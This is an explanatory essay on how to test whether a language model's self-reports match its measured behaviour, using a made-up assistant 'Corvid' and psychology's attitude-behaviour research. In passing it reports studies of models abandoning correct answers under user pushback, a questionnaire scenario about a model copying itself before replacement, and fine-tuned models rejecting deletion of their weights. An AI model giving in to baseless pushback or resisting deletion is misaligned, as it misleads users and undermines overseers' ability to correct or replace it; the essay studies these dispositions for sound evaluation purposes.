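# Testing whether a language model's self-reports match its behaviour: how to aim both at the same disposition

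## What the two probes measure, and how they can miss each other

Chat assistants, which run on language models, will answer questions about themselves. If a user asks an assistant whether it gives in when someone disputes a correct answer, it may say that it does not. Researchers can check that reply by disputing a few hundred of its correct answers and counting how often it backs down. Studies of this kind often find that the reply and the count don't match. Before concluding that the model does not know itself, or that it misrepresents itself, researchers need to establish that the question and the test concerned the same thing, which is easier to get wrong than it seems.

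### How a chat assistant produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for the company's assistant, Claude. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one from that distribution and adds it to the text, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and it picks less likely ones more often as the temperature rises. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, even when it is about the model itself, such as "do you give in under pressure?"

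The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues documents well but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. It often includes a stage in which people rank sample answers and the model is trained to make answers like the higher-ranked ones more likely. Developers call everything after pretraining post-training.

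Pretraining text is full of people, real and fictional, and predicting what they will say next requires some model of each of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They see the Assistant as roughly like a character and the network as its author. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains some odd self-descriptions. For example, when explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A chat assistant's first-person sentence may fit the character without giving any information about the network.

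The model also works from the text in its context window, which is the stretch of text it can refer to while it generates. A session is one conversation within that window, and nothing passes from one session to the next unless software copies it. Before the user types anything, the developer of an application usually places instructions, called the system prompt, at the top of the window. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the developer tells the model that it is playing a math tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student. System prompts can also supply facts. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated who the US president was, because the model's training data would otherwise have led it to deny the fact.

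A model's answer about itself can draw on pretraining text, post-training, the system prompt or earlier turns of the conversation, and a reader usually cannot tell which from the answer alone.

### Dispositions, self-reports and behavioural tests

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain range of situations, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects or adding unrequested warnings to medical advice. A self-fact is a particular truth about a model. How often it gives up correct answers is a self-fact. So are the name of the company that built it and the wording of its system prompt, but neither of those is a disposition. This difference causes much of the mismatch between the two probes.

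A self-report is what a model says about itself when asked. A behavioural test is a set of tasks that show the disposition through what the model does, without asking about it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used both in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often models abandon a correct answer under pushback, using questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They computed a separate rate for each subject and also asked each model to predict its rates.

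Separate rates are needed because a single number rarely describes a disposition. A model might give in often on law and hardly ever on arithmetic, in which case "I sometimes change my answer" is true but almost useless. The situation can also override the disposition, as when a reserved person shouts because a child has run into the road. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares models' agreement with statements about themselves against their choices in scenarios built from those statements. The paper cautions that where people largely agree on the right course of action, a mismatch does not show that the self-assessment was inaccurate.

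### When a report counts as introspection

A model may describe itself correctly without examining itself, so researchers reserve the word "introspection" for self-reports that meet some further condition, usually a causal one. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, splits this into two criteria, accuracy and grounding. A report is accurate if its description is correct, and grounded if the description depends on the internal state and would change if that state were different.

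Accuracy without grounding is common. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training taught it to produce that sentence. Other reports are neither accurate nor grounded. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote it. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not do. They argue that Gemini was most likely mimicking the many human accounts of writing in its training data. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) raises the same concern about self-reports in general, because models can draw convincing ones from encoded memories.

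Researchers disagree about what else a self-report must satisfy to count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan also asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature was high or low. In a low-temperature run it answered correctly, reasoning from how predictable its recent responses had been. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text from which Gemini inferred its answer. It would fail Lindsey's criterion of internality, under which the influence must not pass through the model's own earlier output. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the state internally as its own before putting it into words. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts all four of Lindsey's criteria. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are stricter still, and hold that the existing evidence does not establish this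 kind of self-monitoring in language models. A comparison of self-reports with behaviour can leave this dispute open. It needs to test whether the reports are accurate and give some idea of whether they would stay accurate if the model changed.

Grounding is hard to establish. A grounded report follows the path *T* → *D* → *R*, where *T* is the training that produced the disposition *D*, and *R* is the model's report of *D*. But *T* may also act on *R* directly (*T* → *R*), so that *D* and *R* agree because they share a cause. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of fine-tuning a model to seek risk. The training may also store a sentence like "I am risk-seeking" in the model. If the model then stopped seeking risk, the sentence would remain and the model would keep repeating it.

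In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on correct reports produced this kind of bypass. When they instead altered the model's internal values and trained it to report the altered values, its reports became more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data.

A behavioural test by itself cannot distinguish the two paths. It compares *R* with *D*, and a memorised report scores as well as a grounded one as long as nothing disturbs the model. Telling them apart requires changing *D* without changing the memory, which is why some researchers intervene directly on a model's internal states.

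### The memory-versus-style confound

A self-report can also be accurate, and the behavioural measurement sound, while the two are unrelated. This can easily happen by accident, for instance when the self-report draws on stored facts about the model, or on text in its context, while the behavioural test scores the style of its output. We can call this a "memory-versus-style confound", though that is not an established technical term.

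Suppose a company called Halden Labs releases an assistant called Corvid, and an auditor wants to know whether Corvid's picture of itself is correct. The auditor mentions an upcoming talk to engineers, and some turns later asks Corvid who made it and what the talk is about. Corvid answers 19 of 20 such questions correctly. It gets the company's name from post-training or the system prompt, and the detail about the talk is still in its context window.

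For the behavioural half, the auditor collects 200 of Corvid's replies to ordinary requests. Raters score each one for tone and formatting against Halden's published style guide, which prescribes a plain, formal manner and few bulleted lists. Of the 200 replies, 80 conform. The auditor reports 95 per cent self-knowledge and 40 per cent consistent behaviour, and concludes that Corvid's self-image does not match its conduct.

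That conclusion doesn't follow. "Halden Labs made me" is true whether Corvid's writing is formal or sentimental. Corvid never said anything about its tone, so the raters' scores cannot contradict it. The two percentages aren't on the same scale either, since one is the share of correct answers about provenance and conversation history, and the other is the share of replies that fit a style guide. A quick way to spot this problem is to ask whether both results can be exactly right at once, as they can here.

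The mistake is more tempting in an experiment. If Halden fine-tunes Corvid on a thousand chatty replies that never mention who made it, Corvid's tone may well shift while its answer to "who made you?" stays the same. Self-report and behaviour would then dissociate in the thin sense that one measurement changed and the other did not. But this wouldn't show whether Corvid can report its own tone, because nobody asked Corvid about its tone.

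Something close to this has happened with real models. *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, a LessWrong post, describes 36 fine-tuning runs. In each run, a teacher model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini family wrote 1,000 answers in imitation of another family, and a student model then trained on them. On neutral requests, the students' writing moved about 10.6 percentage points towards the imitated family, as scored by a classifier that recognised the teachers' own answers 82 per cent of the time. The students' claims to belong to that family moved by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The post concludes that writing style and claimed identity are passed on through partly different channels. The experiment did not ask the students to describe their own style, so the result does not show that they misdescribed it.

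Agreement between such measures can also mislead. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, another LessWrong post, put short questions such as "Who are you?" to 190 models without a system prompt. About 8 per cent of the answers gave a name other than the model's official one, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude. One common explanation is that a developer trained its model on a rival's output. If so, the model could have picked up both the rival's name and some of the rival's manner from that training. Its self-report would then match its behaviour without being based on it.

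### Repairing the example

The auditor can fix the Corvid study by aiming both halves at the same behaviour, such as giving up correct answers. In a fresh session, the auditor asks, "Suppose you have correctly answered a multiple-choice question about law, and the user says they think you are wrong but offers no argument. In how many cases out of 100 would you change your answer?" Each reply is a single sample, so the auditor repeats the question over many sessions. Corvid's answers average 5.

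The auditor then gives Corvid 300 law questions under the same system prompt and keeps the 240 that it answers correctly. The auditor objects to each correct answer in the words that the question described, and Corvid changes its answer 84 times, or 35 per cent. With 240 trials the margin of error is about six points either way, so chance does not explain a difference of thirty points.

"Five in a hundred" and "thirty-five in a hundred" cannot both be correct estimates of the same rate. This disagreement may be a genuine conflict, but it must first pass further checks on matching and stability. Blandfort and Pawar's results on the same disposition include a real example of a model reporting its own rate. When asked how often it would cave, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered 0 per cent for every subject.

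The repaired test can still measure style. If the auditor cares about formatting, Corvid can estimate what share of its replies to how-to questions contain a bulleted list, and the auditor can count how many do. The auditor can also run a matched test of memory by comparing Corvid's account of the conversation with the transcript.

For people who audit models, the mismatch can cause errors in both directions. An auditor who compares a model's correct statement of its origin with its off-brand tone may accuse it of misdescribing itself when it has said nothing false. The opposite error is probably worse. A model that correctly recites its maker, version and published principles can look self-aware, and an auditor may then trust what it says about how it behaves under pressure, which those questions didn't test. Auditors are most tempted to do this where behaviour is hardest to test. Blandfort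 and Pawar point out that behavioural evaluations cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that developers may want to rely on its stated values for the rest. Someone who asks a model whether it values honesty, and gets a yes, has learned what the model says about honesty. To learn whether the answer predicts anything, they would have to describe a situation in which honesty has a downside, ask how often the model would tell the truth there, and then measure how often it does.

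## What psychology learned from comparing words with deeds

Auditors of chat assistants face a problem that psychologists met decades earlier. From the 1930s on, psychologists asked people about their attitudes, watched what they did, and repeatedly found that the answers barely predicted the behaviour. Some began to doubt that stable attitudes existed, while others re-examined the questions and found that many were not about the behaviour the researchers had observed.

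### Hotels, letters and thresholds

In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a young Chinese couple. They stopped at 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. About six months later, LaPiere wrote to these places and asked whether they would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no. Places the couple had never visited gave similar answers, so the visit doesn't explain the refusals. *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934) became the textbook case of people saying one thing and doing another.

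LaPiere's study has obvious flaws as a comparison of self-report with behaviour. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, relay an objection from 1973 that whoever answered the letter may not have been the person who had served the couple. The letter also asked about a whole category of people, whereas the clerk at the desk faced two particular guests and the white professor travelling with them. Nearly half the places never replied. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that psychologists had misread the study. They define a true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and argue that LaPiere had found a gap between that tendency and what a questionnaire measures. Their distinction is close to the one between a disposition and a self-report.

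Howerton, Meltzer and Olson tried a similar design in 2012 with bed and breakfasts. Owners declined or ignored a man's emailed honeymoon booking more often when his partner appeared to be a man than a woman. When the researchers telephoned a different set of owners, all of them accepted, whatever the caller's apparent orientation. Both halves of the study recorded an owner's answer to a booking request, so the gap is as much between email and telephone as between words and deeds.

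Studies that measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people did little better. Stephen Corey (1937) measured students' attitudes to cheating, secretly marked their tests, and then let them mark the tests themselves. Attitudes and cheating had almost no correlation. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Allan Wicker's 1969 literature review found correlations rarely above .30 and often near zero.

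People may have given answers they thought respectable, but this is a poor explanation for the whole gap between what they said and what they did. If it explained the gap, as psychologists suspected early on, disguised tests or bodily signals such as sweating should predict behaviour better than plain questions. According to Ajzen and colleagues, few researchers checked, and those who did found that plain questions predicted better.

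Donald Campbell (1963) offered a different explanation in *Social Attitudes and Other Acquired Behavioral Dispositions*. Turning guests away to their faces is harder than writing "no" to a stranger. If a hotelkeeper's prejudice has strength *p*, the hotelkeeper refuses by letter when *p* exceeds a low threshold *a*, and refuses in person only when *p* exceeds a higher threshold *b*. A single disposition can therefore produce three of the four conceivable combinations of answer and act.

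| Answer to the letter | Reception in person | Prejudice needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | *p* below *a* | Consistent |
| Refuses | Accepts | *p* between *a* and *b* | Pseudo-inconsistent |
| Refuses | Refuses | *p* above *b* | Consistent |
| **Accepts** | **Refuses** | **No value of *p* fits** | **Truly inconsistent** |

A hotelkeeper in the last row would have refused the couple in person, which is hard, but not by letter, which is easy. At most one of LaPiere's hotelkeepers can fall in that row, because only one place refused the couple. Most fall in the second row, which Campbell called pseudo-inconsistency. This pattern fits the threshold account, but it would also fit almost any account on which few people refuse in person, including one in which somebody else answered the letter. A proper test has to measure the disposition separately and check that the people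 in the second row are the moderates.

Ajzen and colleagues describe such a test from 2004, in which participants could agree to give money to a scholarship fund, once as a hypothetical question and once for real. Agreeing was easier when the question was hypothetical, so the hypothesis predicted that people who said yes to it and then kept their money would be lukewarm about giving. Their attitudes were no less favourable than those of the people who paid. A reanalysis of data on physical exercise gave a similar result. In support of the hypothesis, Kaiser and colleagues ranked 50 environmental behaviours by difficulty and could predict how likely a person was to do each one from that person's place on the scale. Ajzen and colleagues regard the hypothesis as unsettled but say it cannot explain every case.

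Even so, the argument is a good reason not to compare a single answer with a single act. Suppose that Corvid, the imaginary assistant, says it would abandon a correct answer if the user brought a plausible counter-argument, but then holds firm against a user who merely objects. Corvid has not contradicted itself, because a threshold between the two kinds of pressure would produce this pattern. If Corvid instead says it would withstand the counter-argument and then gives way to the bare objection, a threshold can't explain the mismatch, provided that the counter-argument is harder to resist. The auditor would have to establish that separately, by testing Corvid under both kinds of pressure.

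### The correspondence rule

Campbell's argument applies where the answer and the act concern the same thing. In many of the studies Wicker reviewed, they concerned different things. For instance, researchers would measure white participants' attitudes to Black Americans in general, then record whether the participants signed a petition about library hours after watching a Black or a white person sign it or refuse. A participant who disliked Black Americans might still have signed because they wanted the library to stay open longer.

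Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, turned this complaint into a rule. Any act has a target, an action, a context and a time, and a measure of attitude should specify the same four elements as the measure of behaviour. If the act is signing up for an evening class at a nearby college when the next term starts, the action is signing up, the target is the class, the context is the college and the time is the start of term. To predict whether people will sign up, a researcher should ask them about that exact act. If the researcher doesn't care which college, the question can leave the context open, as long as the record of behaviour does too. We can call a question and a behavioural test that agree in this way a matched probe.

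Ajzen and Fishbein reviewed the existing research and found strong relations between attitude and behaviour only where the two corresponded in at least target and action. Across the studies, the degree of correspondence correlated .83 with the strength of the relation. That figure depends on how the reviewers judged correspondence, so it helps to look for the same pattern within one group of people.

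Davidson and Jaccard (1979, *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*) followed 244 married women in a midwestern American city for two years. They measured the women's attitudes at four levels of specificity and compared each measure with the women's use of the contraceptive pill over that period.

| Attitude towards | Correlation with use of the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | .08 |
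| Birth control pills | .32 |
| Using birth control pills | .53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | .57 |

Each row compares the same women's conduct with their answers to a different question. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so the women's attitudes account for less than 1 per cent of the differences in pill use when the question is most general and about a third when it is most specific. Most of the gain comes from naming the pill and then the act of using it. Specifying the period adds little, which agrees with the weight that Ajzen and Fishbein put on target and action. *Population psychology*, an earlier survey of 270 married women, found that attitudes predicted intentions less well the more the two measures differed in specificity.

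Kraus (1995) pooled eight studies that varied only the specificity of the attitude question. Ajzen and colleagues report that attitudes towards the particular behaviour correlated .54 with it on average, compared with .13 for general attitudes. This makes it less likely that the contraception result depended on an unusually favourable topic.

General questions are still useful, but they need an equally general test. In a 1974 study of religious belief, Fishbein and Ajzen asked people which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. General attitudes to religion were usually poor predictors of any single behaviour, since one believer gives money and another organises the church picnic. When Fishbein and Ajzen added all 100 behaviours together, the correlations rose to between .61 and .71. A model's statement that it values honesty is also general, so its honesty or dishonesty in a single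 task is only weak evidence for or against the statement.

The time element also causes problems that better wording can't fix. Davidson and Jaccard found weaker relations when the gap between attitude and behaviour was two years rather than one, when the women's attitudes changed during the first year, and when events outside their control intervened, as can easily happen to someone who plans to have a child. Stability matters even over a few weeks. In a 1999 study that Ajzen and colleagues cite, undergraduates said twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intention correlated .58 with later studying among those whose intentions had stayed fairly steady, and .08 among the others. A model's stored parameters don't drift between sessions as a student's plans do, but the company running it may replace the model or edit the system prompt, and an old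 self-report then describes a different product.

Asking people what they intend to do is about as close to the act as a question can get, and researchers have since put such questions to language models. People's stated intentions predict their behaviour well but far from perfectly. Ajzen and colleagues give an overall correlation of .53 between the two, from an analysis that combined earlier meta-analyses. The mismatches are mostly cases where people intend to act but don't. Between 26 and 57 per cent of people who intend to do things such as exercise or have a cancer screening fail to do them, while people who don't intend to do them rarely do. Behaviour also changes less than intentions do. In 47 experiments that succeeded in changing people's intentions, the average change in intention was 0.66 standard deviations and the resulting change in behaviour was 0.36.

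A weakness of this literature is that much of the "behaviour" is itself self-reported. Researchers asked the exercisers whether they had exercised and the drug users how often they had taken drugs. People who like to seem consistent can make their second answer fit their first, which would inflate the correlations. Researchers studying a language model avoid this problem because they have the transcript.

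### Making the tests alike in form

Two tests can cover the same subject but differ in format. In an explicit attitude test, people say outright what they think of a group. In an implicit test, researchers infer the attitude from some other response, such as how quickly people sort pictures. Results from the two usually correlate weakly, and some theorists concluded that the tests measure independent kinds of attitude. Payne, Burkley and Stokes objected in *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?* (2008) that the tests differed in many other ways. For example, people might report whether they agree with a sentence about social policy in the explicit test, but have their key presses timed in the implicit one.

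They built a pair of tests without those differences. Participants briefly saw a photograph of a Black or a white face, then a Chinese character they couldn't read. In the implicit version, they rated how pleasant the character was and tried to ignore the face, but their feelings about the face influenced the rating. In the explicit version, they saw the same sequence and rated the face on the same scale. Over four studies, the correlation between the implicit and explicit tests rose as their formats became more alike, and was eventually higher than in most earlier research. Some of the supposed independence of implicit and explicit attitudes had come from comparing a questionnaire with a reaction task.

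Reingold and Merikle had reached a similar design twenty years earlier. In *Using Direct and Indirect Measures to Study Perception Without Awareness* (1988), they looked for a way to show that people take in information they cannot report. The usual method was to find a stimulus that people could not detect when asked about it directly, and then show that it affected some other response. This requires a direct measure that catches everything the person is aware of and convincing evidence that it shows zero awareness, and critics could always dispute both.

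Reingold and Merikle proposed comparing the sensitivity of the direct and indirect measures instead. The researcher keeps the stimuli, response options and scoring the same and changes only the instruction. If people are aware of some information, asking for it directly should draw on it at least as well as asking about something else. So if the indirect measure is more sensitive, something the person cannot report must be influencing the response. If the direct measure is equally or more sensitive, the result doesn't show whether there are unconscious influences.

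A 1991 experiment compared a direct and an indirect test of memory. Participants read aloud one of two words on a screen and ignored the other. Later they saw the ignored words mixed with new ones against a noisy background. Some participants judged whether each word was old or new. Others, whom nobody had asked about memory, judged whether its visual contrast was high or low. The contrast judgments separated old words from new ones better than the recognition judgments did.

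This design would be easy to run on a language model, because a researcher can keep a prompt fixed except for one sentence of instruction. But its assumption is less certain to hold for a language model, because post-training may have taught the assistant stock answers to questions about itself. Those stock answers could make its direct answers worse than its indirect ones, even if the relevant information was available for a report.

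### What an outside observer could have guessed

Matching the question to the behaviour makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't show where a correct answer came from. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) addressed this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* by reviewing experiments in which people explained their own behaviour. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left, yet none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. In another, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

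Such wrong explanations show that people can be mistaken about causes. Researchers ran a further experiment to find out where the explanations come from. Women read a file on a job applicant and rated her on qualities such as intelligence and likeability. The researchers varied several facts across readers, including her academic record, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Each reader then said how much each fact had influenced her ratings. Another group, who never saw the file, estimated how such facts would affect someone's judgment.

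The readers' accounts of what had influenced their ratings closely matched the outsiders' guesses. Both groups were wrong about most of the ratings but right about intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that a good academic record makes a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers had relied on the same common-sense theory as the outsiders instead of observing their own reasoning, so their accounts were accurate when the theory was.

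Comparing how accurately a subject and an outside observer predict the subject's behaviour tests for privileged access, meaning knowledge a subject has of itself that an observer with comparable information lacks. If the observer does as well as the subject, the subject's accuracy is not evidence of privileged access. This matters more for language models because their training text includes a lot about how people behave and, by now, how chat assistants behave. A model that correctly reports a tendency to flatter users may be repeating what people commonly write about assistants.

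Smith and Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), and some of their objections are strong. One is that the researchers learned what effect the coffee had by comparing groups of readers, while each reader saw only one version of the file and couldn't make that comparison. Smith and Miller also complained that the thesis was hard to refute, since Nisbett and Wilson could attribute any correct report to a correct theory. Someone who had noticed the academic record swaying her would have given the same answer as an outsider who guessed. Comparing subjects' answers with outsiders' guesses can tell the two apart only when the subject is unusual enough that the common theory is wrong about her.

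Nisbett and Wilson's claim was also narrower than its reputation suggests, since it concerned only the causes of behaviour. They accepted that people know plenty about themselves that observers don't, such as their plans and what they are attending to. The shopper who can't say why she picked the right-hand stockings may still know how often she buys stockings. Most questions about a model's dispositions are about how often it does something, and a model could answer those well even if it were hopeless at explaining why it does it.

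### Why questionnaires and tasks disagree even in people

In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, Frey and colleagues (2017) tested whether careful modern measures of the same trait agree. They gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. On some, people reported how willing they were to take risks. On others, they reported how often they did risky things such as smoking. The rest were laboratory tasks with money at stake, such as choosing between lotteries or inflating a virtual balloon that earns more with each pump until it bursts.

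Self-reported willingness to take risks correlated only weakly with the laboratory tasks. Although the tasks record what people do, the other results favour the questionnaires. The self-reports shared a general factor, which also extended to the risky activities in people's lives and was highly stable over six months in a subgroup of 109 people. The tasks agreed poorly even with one another. Part of the questionnaires' advantage may arise because people also reported their own risky activities, such as smoking, but that doesn't explain the poor agreement between tasks.

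Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) give two reasons for such results in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* The first is that many behavioural tasks are unreliable measures of individuals, and noise in either measure lowers the correlation between them. Experimenters often prefer tasks in which nearly everyone shows the same effect. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and almost everyone slows down when the word "red" appears in green. The effect is dependable, but people differ too little for the task to rank them well. The second reason is that the two measures call for different things. On a self-control questionnaire, people describe what they are usually like across all the situations that come to mind. In a task, they respond to one artificial situation with clear instructions, often while trying to do their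 best, so someone can excel at the Stroop task and still have poor self-control in daily life.

A weak relation between a questionnaire and a set of tasks isn't unique to AI, and it doesn't by itself show that a model lacks self-knowledge, though it doesn't rule that out either. Unreliability is the easier of the two explanations to check in a model, because a researcher can repeat a test hundreds of times in fresh sessions, and the model doesn't get bored or remember earlier attempts.

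In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' questionnaire scores on 20 patterns, such as orderliness and financial risk-taking, with the models' choices in concrete scenarios. The average gap was 22.7 percentage points. Two halves of the scenarios gave very similar profiles, with a correlation of .933, so noisy behaviour can't account for much of the gap. But the gap may also reflect a difference in what the two scores measure. The questionnaire score comes from agreement with general statements, while the behavioural score is the share of scenarios in which the model picked one of two options. A model that rates itself four out of five for being organised has not predicted that it will choose the organised option 75 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues also averaged behaviour over several settings, including first-person choices and the execution of tasks,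 although a model's profile often changed from one setting to another.

Questionnaires for language models look weakest on the context element of the correspondence rule. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) raises this concern about models that act through software tools. A questionnaire might describe in three sentences a chance for the model to copy itself before being replaced, then ask for a yes or no. An agent at work would have to piece the same situation together from emails, chat messages and files, and could act on it in many ways that no questionnaire lists. The two situations nominally share a target and an action, but little else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that whether questionnaire answers carry over to agents' behaviour is still an empirical question.

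The correlations in the human research don't transfer to a study of a single model. They mostly show whether people who say they take more risks than others really do, and that ranking can be perfect even if everybody understates their risk-taking by half. With only one model, there is nothing to rank. The study compares a stated rate with a measured one, like Corvid's 5 in a hundred against 35, and a human correlation of .53 can't be used to judge how close those two numbers should be.

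## When a disagreement counts as a genuine conflict

Ajzen and Fishbein's list of target, action, context and time needs additions for language models, because one model can play many characters at once, its operator can change its instructions overnight, and it will answer on whatever scale the question offers. The question and the behavioural test must match in subject, act, range of situations, time, scale and answer options.

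### The network or the character

The word "you" in a question to a chat assistant could refer to several things. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, distinguish the model's weights (its trained parameters), the running process, the family of models it belongs to, the goal it pursues and its preferences. They fine-tuned five models on short dialogues that stated one of these identities and expressed no wishes or values. Models that learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights, while those that learned to identify with their family became less likely to reject it. Before this training, the models accepted an identical copy running elsewhere as the same self in fewer than 1 per cent of their answers.

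An auditor usually measures behaviour in conversations other than the one in which the model describes itself. If "How often do you give in?" refers to the current conversation, "never" is correct in a fresh session, since nobody has objected yet. The auditor should therefore specify what "you" refers to, for instance this model, with these instructions, across many conversations.

Which character is answering also matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), for example, a model asked directly whether it was conscious said no 23 times out of 25, but under other framings, including fiction and a diary, it gave self-descriptions inconsistent with that denial.

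An auditor cannot check a model's self-reports by counting alone. The auditor can count how often a character gives in to pushback, but then has to decide whether that count describes the character or the network that plays it. A rate for the network has to cover every character it can play, from an agreeable helper to a chess coach who concedes nothing, and someone has to decide how much weight each one gets. A self-report in the helper's voice is a poor estimate of that rate. If the self-report is instead taken to be about the character, the auditor can hold the character fixed, and a system prompt that turns the helper into the coach changes which character is being tested.

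Philosophers have proposed several candidates for the owner of a model's mental states, if it has any. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds the instance-persona, which is roughly one character in one conversation, and the model-persona, which is roughly that character wherever the model adopts it. Something like the model-persona suits an audit best. The audit's subject is then a particular set of weights with a particular persona, system prompt and sampling settings, across many conversations. This is also what users interact with. An auditor can adopt this definition without deciding what, if anything, has a mind.

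Suppose the operator's prompt includes the sentence "You never back down when you are right," and the assistant repeats this when asked. If the behavioural test leaves the prompt out, it measures a different disposition from the one the assistant reported, so a disagreement between them is not a genuine conflict. If the test includes the prompt and the assistant still backs down when it is right, the conflict is genuine and the self-report is wrong, even though whoever wrote the prompt introduced the mistake.

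Giving a model a fixed persona can make its self-reports more consistent without making them match its behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave each of 11 models 30 character descriptions. The descriptions made self-reports more consistent between sessions in three quarters of the model-task combinations. But they did not produce a reliable positive link between self-report and behaviour across sessions in any of the nine models that had shown none before.

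### What else the question has to specify

When a question comes from a human questionnaire, it is easy to mistake which act it refers to in an assistant. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* gives the example of a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes. If a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, an assistant with this tendency might take the user's perspective or the friend's, which would lead to opposite advice. The paper therefore rewrites such statements as recommendations an assistant could make, and drops those with no equivalent, such as sweating when anxious.

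The pushback test has a similar problem. It counts only the correct answers that a model abandons, so the score depends partly on an answer key. A model could predict its reaction to every objection and still misjudge its score, because it doesn't know which of its answers were right. The question should therefore state that the answer was correct and describe the objection, as the repaired question to Corvid did.

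A rate also has no single true value until someone specifies the mixture of situations it covers. Suppose a model gives in on 60 per cent of law questions and 10 per cent of arithmetic questions. Its overall rate is 35 per cent if the test has equal numbers of each, and 50 per cent if four fifths of the questions are about law.

The self-report also has to describe the model as it was when its behaviour was measured. Even without a change by the operator, training a model to describe itself can make its description out of date. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour and found that this also changed the behaviour, so a tuned model partly described how it had behaved before the tuning.

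A difference in scale can produce a mismatch even when everything else agrees. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) posed the same decision in three ways. One version told models to act if the probability of an event exceeded, say, one third. Another said that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm, and the third offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. Anyone who wants the best average result should act at the same probability in all three. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. Their answers still rose and fell with the same underlying estimate, so they were converting one estimate into action inconsistently. The strongest models showed little of this inconsistency.

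Finally, the answer options should cover what the model can do in the test. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, a model plays an airline's customer-service agent, and a simulated customer keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids. The agent can break the policy, refuse, or transfer the customer to a human. If the self-report question offers only "break the policy" and "refuse", a model that usually transfers customers has no accurate answer to choose.

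### Measuring the gap

Let *p*ₛ be the probability that the model shows the behaviour in situation *s*, and let *w*ₛ be the share of the stated range that consists of such situations. The rate of behaviour over the range is

*b* = Σ *w*ₛ*p*ₛ

If *r* is the model's own estimate of that rate, the divergence is

*d* = *r* − *b*

A negative *d* means that the model understates the behaviour. The auditor can't observe *b* directly, so they estimate it by dividing the number of times the behaviour occurred by the number of trials. When there are separate rates for several subjects, the signed bias is the average of the divergences. If the model overstates one rate by 20 points and understates another by 20, the two errors cancel in the signed bias, so Blandfort and Pawar also report the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction.

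Unlike signed bias, correlation measures whether the model predicts higher rates where it shows the behaviour more often. Suppose it predicts rates of 5, 3 and 1 per cent for law, history and arithmetic, and the measured rates are 60, 40 and 20 per cent. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model understates its rate by 37 points on average. If it instead predicts 40 per cent for all three, its signed bias is zero, but its predictions don't show which subject has the highest rate. A study that reports only one of these measures can therefore make the same model look good or bad at predicting its own behaviour, depending on which measure it reports.

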